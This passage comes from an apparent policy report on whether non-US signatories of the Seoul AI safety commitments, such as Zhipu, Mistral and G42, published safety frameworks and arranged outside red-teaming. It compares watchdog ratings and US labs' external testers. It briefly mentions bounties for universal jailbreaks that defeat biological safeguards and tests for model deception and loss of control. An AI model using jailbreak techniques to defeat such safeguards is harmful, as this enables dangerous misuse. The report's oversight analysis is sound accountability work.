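Whether Zhipu broke its pledge depends partly on whether GLM-5 was frontier AI. A strict comparison suggests it was not, since its successor, GLM-5.2, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index in August 2026, well behind Claude Opus 5 at 63. But Zhipu presents itself as a competitor to the leaders. In a press release for the earlier GLM-4.5, reposted by Content Engine, it said that OpenAI had named it as one of the few companies able to build rival models, and that it was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. Having used the pledge to promote a model, Zhipu can't easily argue that its models were too weak for the pledge to apply.

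| Question | GLM-5 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Was it frontier AI? | Yes, going by how Zhipu markets itself; probably not on a strict comparison | Nearly: 60 on the same index, against 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5 |
| Did outsiders test it for severe risks? | No test before release, by Zhipu's own answer | Accounts differ |
| Did Zhipu arrange the test? | No | It gave security partners access, but perhaps only to find bugs |
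| Did the test come before release, and did Zhipu use the results? | No | Possibly before the weights came out; use of results unknown |
| Did Zhipu explain this publicly? | Yes, in its survey answer | In part: it gave a reason for the delay but no safety results |

The verdict on Zhipu is "not kept". It would be "partly kept" if Zhipu showed that its partners had assessed the dangers of GLM-5.3 before the weights were released. Mistral gets the better verdict because it said directly that outsiders were red-teaming its model, whereas the same claim about Zhipu comes from secondhand accounts. Under the strict definition of frontier AI, Zhipu's verdict would be "cannot be told".

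Zhipu's verdict is also partly due to its candour, since it answered a question that Mistral left unanswered. Its admission satisfies the narrow reading of the pledge. Among the nine companies, those with a verdict of "cannot be told" did not necessarily do more testing than Zhipu.

The verdict on both MiniMax and 01.AI is "cannot be told". The evidence doesn't show whether MiniMax has released a frontier model since signing or whether outsiders tested one. 01.AI may have had no frontier model to test.

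## How watchdogs and researchers judged compliance

Because the Seoul pledge has no inspector, non-profits and researchers judged compliance themselves. Most of them judged safety frameworks, which anyone can download and read. Only the Future of Life Institute systematically checked whether outsiders had tested the models, and its index covers two of the nine non-US signatories, Mistral AI and Zhipu.

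### No official verdict

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge, but the UK government's page for the commitments does not assess whether anyone complied. It records only its publication in May 2024 and the addition of new signatories in February 2025.

Either government may have published an assessment elsewhere, but some evidence suggests that none was available in 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, a survey by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, takes its compliance figures from a non-profit's tracker, though the agency would presumably have preferred an official count.

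### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The tracker belongs to the Midas Project, an American technology watchdog. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, launched the tracker on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU summarises the same results differently, with six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short.

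The Midas Project describes the pledge as a promise to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies. This description covers the safety frameworks but not the separate promise of external red-teaming. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously or deceive people.

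Mistral is the only non-US signatory that the announcement names among the ten. Six companies received F grades, and METR later counted six original signatories without a full safety framework: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Zhipu. If these are the same six, then four of the seven non-US companies on the tracker failed, while Cohere, G42 and Naver did better. The matching totals suggest this but don't prove it.

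Publishing a document did not satisfy the Midas Project, which still counts Meta and xAI among the ten although both had published one. Johnston's posts on the forum LessWrong, under the name tylerjohnston, suggest why. He objected that Meta limits its security measures to what is "commercially practicable", and that Google's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. He asked whether policies with such disclaimers fulfil a commitment at all, which is a fair question because a promise is weak if the company may drop a safeguard whenever it becomes expensive.

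Johnston also told readers not to take his grades too seriously. He called them one opinionated view of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. A company's actual testing could in principle affect its grade, but if the company had said nothing about testing, the grade had to rest on its documents.

Johnston himself concluded that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. Supporters of voluntary frameworks had argued that companies would compete to be the safest to win staff and public trust, but he saw little urgency or rigour. They had also argued that companies would experiment and regulators could then copy what worked. He replied that the policies differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks".

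The tracker's results are easy to misread in secondhand accounts. ITU says the Seoul signatories pledged to conduct red-team testing, then reports that six of them fully met the commitments. A reader could conclude that six companies had carried out the promised red-teaming, but the Midas Project never established that.

### How many companies published a framework

The simplest measure of compliance is METR's list of published frameworks. In December 2025 METR listed twelve signatories with a framework for severe risks and six without, and mentioned IBM and Samsung separately. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI say the same six companies have published nothing.

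METR (2025) had already counted the same twelve in March 2025. No other signatory published its first framework in the following nine months, so the deadline seems to have stopped having an effect as soon as it passed.

The result depends a good deal on who and what one counts:

| Rule of counting | All signatories | Non-US signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published, original signatories only | 10 of 16 (63%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
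| Framework published, everyone who has signed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| The same, with IBM's and Samsung's partial documents | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Framework contains capability thresholds | 9 of 20 (45%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

The second row is the fairest summary of who had published by December 2025. The first row omits MiniMax and 01.AI, which by then had had ten months to publish. The third equates Samsung's framework for on-device models with one for severe risks.

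Nine of the eleven American companies had published a framework, or ten if IBM counts, compared with three of the nine other signatories, a large difference that the overall figure of 60% obscures. The last row is stricter and counts only frameworks that specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous without further protection. G42 is the only non-US signatory that meets this test. Under the Seoul text, companies are meant to set thresholds for intolerable risk, so this row is arguably closer to what they promised than a count of published frameworks.

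These figures are a year old, and some of the missing companies may have published policies since. Mistral and Zhipu had still not published one when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. METR's newer page, *Published company policies*, tracks successive versions of companies' policies.

METR says that listing a document does not mean endorsing its content, and that it wants to make comparison and criticism easier. METR itself compared the twelve frameworks by checking each for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting development and a schedule for evaluations. G42's framework contains all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's 2024 framework contains five and Cohere's contains four.

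The comparison records whether an element is present, so a vague sentence can count the same as a detailed procedure. The element closest to outside testing is "accountability", which METR defines as intentions to set up internal and external oversight of the policy. All twelve frameworks include it, even Naver's, which contains no promise to show a model to any outsider before release. METR set out to describe policies, so its comparison is not evidence that outsiders tested anything.

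### SaferAI's ratings

Stelling and colleagues rated the quality of the promises in the same twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria, drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

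G42 scored 24% overall, third behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). The median was 18%, and Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) scored lowest. The standard is deliberately higher than anything the AI industry has reached. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from across the twelve frameworks would still score only 51%.

G42's lead over Naver and Cohere calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses. A framework written with the raters' help is likely to do well on their criteria. METR's comparison puts the three companies in the same order, but METR also helped G42.

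Several criteria cover the role of outsiders. On external audit, G42 scored 90%, the highest of the twelve companies, for committing to annual external audits and to seeking expert advice on its assessments. Cohere scored 25% for its penetration tests and its red-teaming with outside parties. No company scored above 25% on having outsiders vet its evaluation methods, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders' reports. The lack of that promise makes any test a developer arranges less reliable, because the developer risks less by commissioning a report it can suppress.

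But these ratings are based on what the companies promised. G42 earned its 90% for audits that nobody has publicly confirmed, and Naver earned 90% for evaluation frequency because of a quarterly schedule it has since dropped.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underrate a company that does good work but writes little about it, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. They also suggest that companies behind the leaders may face less pressure to carry out their promises, and so risk less by making ambitious ones. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five they consider to be at the frontier received the best score.

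In 2024 SaferAI rated companies on all their public documents, including model cards and research papers. It later narrowed the ratings to frameworks because these are lasting commitments, whereas a model card may describe something the company did only once. Rating every document had also favoured large companies that publish a lot. These are good reasons if the aim is to compare policies, but the change removed the documents most likely to name an outside tester.

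The range of evidence considered also affects the rankings. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on some points. AI Lab Watch, a website that grades developers on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 index is the broadest of these assessments, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

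Zhipu got a D- overall, with 0.88 points out of 4.3. Mistral got an F with 0.33, the lowest score of the nine companies. Even the top company, Anthropic, got only a C+, with 2.66 points. Zhipu and Mistral both got an F on risk assessment, the area that includes outside testing.

Risk assessment has six indicators, three of which concern outsiders:

- whether independent experts check the developer's own safety evaluations
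- whether independent experts get meaningful access to test the model before release
- whether the company pays people who report flaws in the model's behaviour.

The second of these comes closest to the Seoul promise. If every indicator in an area counted equally, it would make up a sixth of the risk assessment grade and a thirty-sixth of the overall grade, or less than 3%. The reviewers did not have to weight the indicators equally, so the real share may differ. Still, readers can learn almost nothing from Zhipu's D- about whether it arranged outside tests. Zhipu's "no" on that question appears in the evidence the Institute collected for the indicator.

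The Institute also scores the Seoul commitments under a separate indicator, which it places in the information sharing category and defines as adherence to pledges to develop safety frameworks. So even the organisation that examines outside testing most closely does not count such testing when it scores compliance with the Seoul pledge.

The reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu's D- for safety frameworks also reflects its dedicated safety team. Giving a company marks on frameworks for promising to publish one is odd when it did not do so, though the effect on the grade was small.

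The Institute collected its evidence for the index before Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 and before Mistral arranged outside red-teaming of Large 4 in October. Mistral's F on risk assessment and this report's verdict of "partly kept" rest on different evidence, so they are compatible.

### Does a published framework mean that outsiders tested the models?

The main criticism is that most of these assessments measure what is easy to see. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a company has published a framework, but it may be impossible to find out whether an outside biologist tried to extract dangerous instructions from its model. Yet the pledge covers external red-teaming too. The table shows how the assessments cover the nine non-US signatories.

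| Company | Tracker, February 2025 | Framework elements, December 2025 | Rating of framework | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Covered | 4 of 9 | 8% | Not covered |
| G42 | Covered | 9 of 9 | 24% | Not covered |
| Mistral AI | Covered | No framework | Not rated | F |
| Naver | Covered | 5 of 9 | 10% | Not covered |
| Samsung Electronics | Covered | Partial document, not compared | Not rated | Not covered |
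| Technology Innovation Institute | Covered | No framework | Not rated | Not covered |
| Zhipu AI | Covered | No framework | Not rated | D- |
| MiniMax | Not covered | No framework | Not rated | Not covered |
| 01.AI | Not covered | No framework | Not rated | Not covered |

Only the last column comes from an assessment that systematically examined actual testing. It omits the other seven companies because the Future of Life Institute chose mainly companies with the most capable models, judged partly by a public leaderboard, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. This selection is a sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves out the smaller signatories, about whose testing the least is known, and includes two Chinese companies that never signed, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. No index or tracker has graded MiniMax or 01.AI. A separate study of the White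 House commitments scored companies on red-teaming, but under the terms of that earlier pledge.

The criticism would matter less if companies that publish frameworks also tended to arrange outside tests. The index's risk assessment grades are a rough way to check this. The five companies that had published a framework got three C+s, a D+ and a D-, while the four that hadn't all got an F. Publication seems to go with better testing.

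There are several reasons not to rely on this pattern. Half of the indicators behind these grades concern a company's internal tests. All five companies with frameworks are American, and most are much richer than Mistral or Zhipu, so money could explain both the frameworks and the tests. The pattern is also weaker among the companies with the lowest grades, where xAI had a framework but got a lower overall grade than Zhipu, which had none.

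Among the non-US signatories, a more complete framework does not always mean more outside testing, at least on the present evidence. G42's framework has all nine of METR's elements, but the company has not named anyone who tested its models for severe risks. Mistral has no published framework, yet it is the only one of the nine companies that has itself announced arranging outside red-teaming for a severe risk.

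The framework counts still have some value, because companies promised at Seoul to publish a framework by a deadline, and a company that published nothing broke that promise. But it is a mistake to present the counts as a measure of the whole pledge, as ITU's summary comes close to doing.

### Silence and poor practice

Companies with low grades can reply that outsiders see only what they publish, and the Future of Life Institute largely accepts this. It says that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, that it cannot verify companies' claims and that it has to assume official reports are true. Its grades can therefore be too low for a careful company that publishes little, or too high for a careless one whose reports make it sound responsible.

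At least one developer appears to have done more testing than it disclosed. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek, which got an F on risk assessment, is said to have evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without publishing the results. Those tests were internal, so they would not count as external evaluations, but a company that doesn't publish its internal tests might not publish external ones either.

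The reply is weaker for the Seoul signatories than for DeepSeek, because the signatories promised to explain what part outsiders play. But readers can't tell from a single letter grade for risk assessment whether a company failed to arrange tests or only failed to explain what it did. Homewood and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Outsiders can't settle that by careful reading without access to the company.

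### Companies under different laws

Another objection is that Western assessors expect developers to follow Western practices. Chinese developers answer mainly to regulators, so assessors who look for published frameworks could make them seem worse than they are.

To counter this, the Future of Life Institute gave the reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area, along with the EU Code of Practice and American state laws, as background rather than a marking scheme. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University of China. Most of the others work at universities in the United States, Canada or Britain.

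If anything, these allowances may have helped Zhipu. In its previous index, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. In July 2026 it wrote that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Giving companies credit for legally required practices is a reasonable way to grade overall safety, since the public benefits from a good practice whether or not a law requires it.

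Zhipu, Mistral and G42 all agreed to the same text, so the standard for judging whether a company kept its word is the same in Beijing, Paris and Abu Dhabi. National law can affect where the evidence is kept, for example in a regulator's files instead of on a website, and assessors should look there if they can. But a company that wanted its regulator's approval to count as outside testing could have said so when it signed, or at any time since.

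## How the US signatories compare

The eleven American signatories made the same promise as the nine others, so their record gives some idea of how much outside testing is reasonable to expect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all named outsiders who tested a recent flagship model for severe risks, which none of the other nine has done. But xAI's record looks much like Mistral's before October 2026, and there is little recent evidence on the other six American companies.

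### Who tested the leading American models

The Future of Life Institute collected these details from model cards and survey answers up to 3 June 2026.

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
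| Severe risks | Cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour | Cyberattacks, biology, deception | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Cyberattacks, biology, deception, loss of control |
| Deepest access | Unreleased versions, with the model's full written reasoning | A version without safety filters or training to refuse | Safety filters off | A version without safety filters or training to refuse |
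| Longest continuous access | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Publication | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review | Testers need approval to publish results from before release | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary | Not stated; Meta summarises Apollo's findings |

OpenAI gave its testers early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final release candidates. The British institute also saw prototype safeguards, the company's policy on biological content and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. A tester with this information can look for weak points directly instead of guessing where they are.

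Anthropic earned the index's highest overall grade, but its outside testing of Opus 4.7 looks narrower. The index lists one tester and no outside test for biological risks, and Anthropic did not answer the survey's questions about the depth and length of access.

Anthropic and OpenAI also pay outsiders who find a universal jailbreak for dangerous biological questions, meaning a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards against answering them. Anthropic offers up to $35,000, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one found in GPT-5.5. Participants in both programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements.

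Even these companies' tests have weaknesses. OpenAI's external testers finished after many of the company's own teams had started using GPT-5.5, whereas Meta's finished before Muse Spark was in similarly wide use inside the company. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety evaluations and did not mention them in the model card. Anthropic and Meta said they released the same version that went through their final evaluations.

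All four have at least partly kept the pledge by the standard applied to the non-US signatories. A rating of "kept" also requires a company to describe what it did with the results, which the Belfer Center found companies seldom do in public.

xAI's verdict would be "cannot be told". Its model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, specifies no external testing before release, and the company did not answer the Institute's survey.

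The Institute also found no sign that any of the nine companies in its index had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations. In such a review, outsiders check whether the company ran its tests properly and interpreted the results fairly. Without one, a company could choose an easy test and report a reassuring score. The leading American companies did no better on this form of outside scrutiny than Mistral or Zhipu.

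*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. All six are Seoul signatories. The plan follows a voluntary accord that the same group signed at the White House in September, with xAI listed under its own name, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The plan's effect will depend largely on whether the auditors examine the companies' evaluations or only their internal procedures.

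### Newer agreements with the American government

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers may give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*).

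Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that Meta had not joined by late June, when the White House was urging it to submit its models. Meta had arranged plenty of private testing for Muse Spark by then, so a company can do well on the Seoul pledge without its home government's help.

An agreement allows tests but doesn't prove that any took place. xAI signed its agreement about six months after the Grok 4.1 model card appeared, so signing could improve the company's record only for later models.

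The public may not learn much about the government's tests either. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not released the document when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

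### The Americans' slow start

Outside testing was much less established when the companies signed in Seoul. By April 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute the access promised at Bletchley, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Only Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, had let the institute test a model before release.

Anthropic had just released Claude 3 without letting the institute test it first. The newsletter calls Claude 3 the most powerful model available to the public at the time. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Others at the companies worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed releases.

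The companies may not have broken any written promise, since nobody published the text of an agreement. A commenter on the newsletter concluded that there was probably a verbal agreement, partly because the companies did not deny it when asked. That seems plausible, and if so, the companies broke the spirit of a promise whose exact terms are unknown.

By 2026 the British institute had tested both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before release, so Anthropic and OpenAI had overcome the practical obstacles within two years. The first seven non-US signatories have now had more than two and a half years since signing.

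### The gap in published frameworks

In December 2025, METR counted safety frameworks from nine of the eleven American signatories (all but IBM and Inflection) and from three of the nine others. If the twelve frameworks had been distributed at random among the twenty signatories, the Americans would have had nine or more about 4% of the time, so pure chance is an unlikely explanation. But if one of the American frameworks had come from a foreign company instead, the split would have been eight to four, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time.

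Much of the gap between American and foreign signatories comes from the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), which were all American and all published a framework. Among the other signatories, three of five American companies and three of nine foreign companies published one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. Being American may still have made a company more likely to publish a framework, but these figures are weak evidence for that.

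### Forum members and early signatories

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had arranged external red-teaming. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it disclosed too little.

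OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Forum members scored much higher overall than non-members, and the companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher than those that signed in September. On external red-teaming, the indicator closest to the Seoul promise, Forum members still scored higher, but the July and September groups scored almost the same.

| Group | Average overall score | Credit for external red-teaming |
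|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 74% | 4 of 6 |
| Other companies | 41% | 4 of 10 |
| Signed July 2023 | 69% | 4 of 7 |
| Signed September 2023 | 45% | 4 of 8 |

Signing early probably made little difference by itself. Six of the seven July signatories were Forum members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average.

Forum membership could help in practical ways. The Forum coordinated and helped to fund a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories that examined whether language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological threats. Few companies could easily run such a trial alone. But causation may also run the other way, because companies that already took severe risks seriously had more reason to found or join the Forum.

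The external red-teaming scores also need careful interpretation. Cohere and Nvidia earned credit for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a 2023 event by Humane Intelligence. IBM had hired an outside firm to red-team its Granite models, and Inflection had commissioned outside experts, but neither received credit, because they published too little about the work. Microsoft wrote that it was building external red-teaming capacity but did not make clear whether outsiders had tested its models. Amazon received no credit because of a lack of evidence, although the study notes elsewhere that the company reported using external red-teaming.

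Joining a public event could therefore earn more credit than paying for a private test. This is a reasonable way to score openness, but it makes the study only a rough guide to who tested what. The study is also a poor basis for comparing US and non-US signatories, because Cohere is the only non-US Seoul signatory it covers. Cohere got credit for external red-teaming, while four of the nine American signatories in the study did not.

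### Money and the supply of testers

OpenAI gives its outside testers free use of its models and offers to pay all of them, though some decline the payment. A large American developer can afford this more easily than a young company such as Mistral.

Money doesn't fully explain the differences between companies. IBM and Samsung are very large, but neither has a public record of detailed outside testing for severe risks. Government institutes can also test models without charging the developer. OpenAI reports no financial ties with CAISI or the British institute, apart from the free credits that let testers use its models.

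A shortage of skilled testers may matter as much as money. Apollo Research tested models for three of the four American companies in the table, and Irregular and SecureBio each worked for two. METR turned down a direct evaluation of GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked the capacity. If OpenAI can't get every tester it wants, Naver or the Technology Innovation Institute may have trouble attracting one, especially for a model that few people consider dangerous. A company that tried and failed to find testers could still say so publicly, since the Seoul text calls for companies to explain what part outsiders play.

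### A safety institute at home

Google DeepMind's early cooperation in London suggests having an institute nearby helps. OpenAI has also benefited from CAISI's tests of its models' biological and cyber abilities. As of August 2026, South Korea's institute had no channel for testing unreleased models, so Naver and Samsung lacked an option that OpenAI had.

The index lists only one outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7, and it is British. It lists no government body for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Muse Spark. A company with a weak home institute can look abroad or hire a private firm. Foreign institutes may have less reason to help a company with few users in their country, and a Chinese company might hesitate to give an American agency an unreleased model. These obstacles excuse Zhipu more than they excuse Cohere or Mistral.

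Testing by a developer's home government can also raise doubts about independence. Officials at the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A government that wants its companies to succeed has an interest in what its testers find, though that doesn't make their results wrong.

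### Distance from the frontier and open release

Companies with the strongest models have the most reason to arrange outside tests, and the Seoul pledge clearly applies to them. This fits the strong records of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It may also explain why IBM and Inflection, which were not competing to build the strongest models, did less.

xAI is the awkward case. The Institute's questionnaire lists its Grok 4 among frontier models, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5 and Zhipu's GLM-4.6. xAI is also American and had published a safety framework. Yet the record for Grok 4.1 names no outside tester. Being close to the frontier gives a company a reason to seek outside tests, but it clearly doesn't ensure that the company will.

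Open release explains less of the difference in external testing. Meta and Nvidia were both releasing open models when Wang and colleagues credited them with external red-teaming, and Meta had used outside experts as well as the public event. Wang and colleagues gave no such credit to Amazon, whose flagship model was closed. Open release does coincide with weak testing records at Mistral and Zhipu, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their flagship models closed.

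### What so few companies can show

The main difficulty is the overlap among the likely causes. The six Forum members are all American, well funded, and signatories of the first White House commitments. No statistical method can separate the effects of traits that nearly always occur together, least of all with twenty companies. Publishing habits also distort the comparison, because a company that describes its tests well will look better than one that tests just as much but publishes little.

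xAI, IBM and Inflection show that an American headquarters does not guarantee a good public record, and Mistral, a non-US company, arranged outside red-teaming of Large 4. The evidence best supports the view that outside testing became routine at a few leading developers, which happen to be American, and that nationality itself had a smaller effect. But the index leaves out thirteen of the twenty signatories, and their answers to its question about commissioned tests could change that view considerably.

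## What followed a broken pledge, and which rules now require outside testing

There is no public record of any signatory facing an official penalty for missing the Seoul deadline. Governments have since written binding rules that can apply to some of the nine non-US signatories. Most of these rules require companies to disclose what outside testers did, and only the European Union comes close to requiring outside tests.

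### The price of missing the deadline

The Seoul text has no procedure for expelling signatories. The UK government's page for the commitments records additions to the list but no removals, so Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) can still call themselves signatories. Non-profits such as the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute issued the public rebukes, which don't seem to have done much harm. When the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F, the company responded by criticising the institute's approach.

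The visible evidence suggests that developers did not lose business over broken pledges, although such losses are harder to rule out because a customer who quietly chose another supplier would leave no public record. Zhipu advertised its Seoul signature when it launched GLM-4.5 in July 2025, five months after it missed the deadline. Zhipu and MiniMax both sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026 without a published safety framework. The American government put Zhipu on an export blacklist in January 2025, but that was before the deadline and concerned alleged help to China's military.

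### What the later summits did with the pledge

The Paris summit in February 2025 was the obvious occasion for governments to check which companies had published a framework. Its joint statement mentioned the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul in a single clause and did not assess whether companies had kept them. Britain, which had announced the pledge with South Korea nine months earlier, declined to sign the statement, as did the United States.

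The Delhi summit a year later drew more signatures. According to MeriTalk, more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration, which MeriTalk saw as part of a shift towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation. "Secure and trusted AI" is one of the declaration's seven pillars, alongside economic growth and access to AI resources. Iran and Russia also signed, and a text that all these governments can accept is unlikely to name companies that broke a promise.

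Britain may get another chance through the G20 group of large economies. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Seven of the nine non-US signatories are based in G20 countries, and the other two, G42 and TII, are based in the United Arab Emirates.

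### Which binding rules mention outsiders

| Rule | Developers it covers | What it asks about outsiders | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Independent external evaluation, with two exceptions, if the company follows the Code | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of very large models offered in South Korea | No required outside test | Since 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
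| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models; the main duties need revenue above $500 million | Disclosure of the part outsiders play | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Similar to California | Disclosure, and a yearly independent audit | From 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

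China's registration rules, which cover Zhipu's public services, also involve a check before launch, but not for severe risks.

### The European Union

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations, and models with openly released weights are not exempt. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, but the Act allows either their own staff or outsiders to do this.

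The requirement for outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories have independent external evaluators test a systemic-risk model, as well as testing it themselves. A company can skip the external evaluation for a given risk if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. G42 similarly presumes a model safe if it scores below another that someone has cleared, and both rules are weak if the comparison relies on poor benchmarks.

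The other exception is for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Skilled testers are scarce, so a smaller developer might legitimately need this exception. But a company could also start looking only a few weeks before launch and report that no one was available, so regulators will need to ask when the search began.

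Appendix 3.4 covers testing conditions, such as the testers' skills, access and time. It gives 20 working days as an example of enough time to test for most risks. That is far more than the week or less that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Mistral, which signed the Code, much depends on when each model came out. If its flagships count as systemic-risk models, the position is as follows:

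- Medium 3 came out in May 2025, before the duties began, so Mistral has until August 2027 to bring it into line.
- Large 3, from December 2025, fell under the duties at once, though the Commission could not impose fines until the following August.
- Large 4 came out in October 2026, when fines were already possible.

The Commission could therefore ask Mistral today who tested Large 4 and for how long, but the Code might not require Mistral to publish the answer.

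Cohere has also signed the Code. A developer that has not signed must still comply with the Act but can propose another way to do so. If Zhipu offered a systemic-risk model in Europe, it could argue that its own tests were enough, and the Commission would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

### South Korea

The Korean law matters most for Naver and Samsung. A developer that uses at least 10^26 operations to train a model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and report the results to the science ministry. The developer's own staff can do all of this. For "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices, companies have a duty to try to obtain certification in advance.

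The penalties are also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. No public evidence shows that Naver or Samsung has trained a model above the threshold. As of August 2026, the country's safety institute had no channel for testing unreleased models, so a Korean company that wanted a government test before launch would have had to go abroad.

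### American state laws

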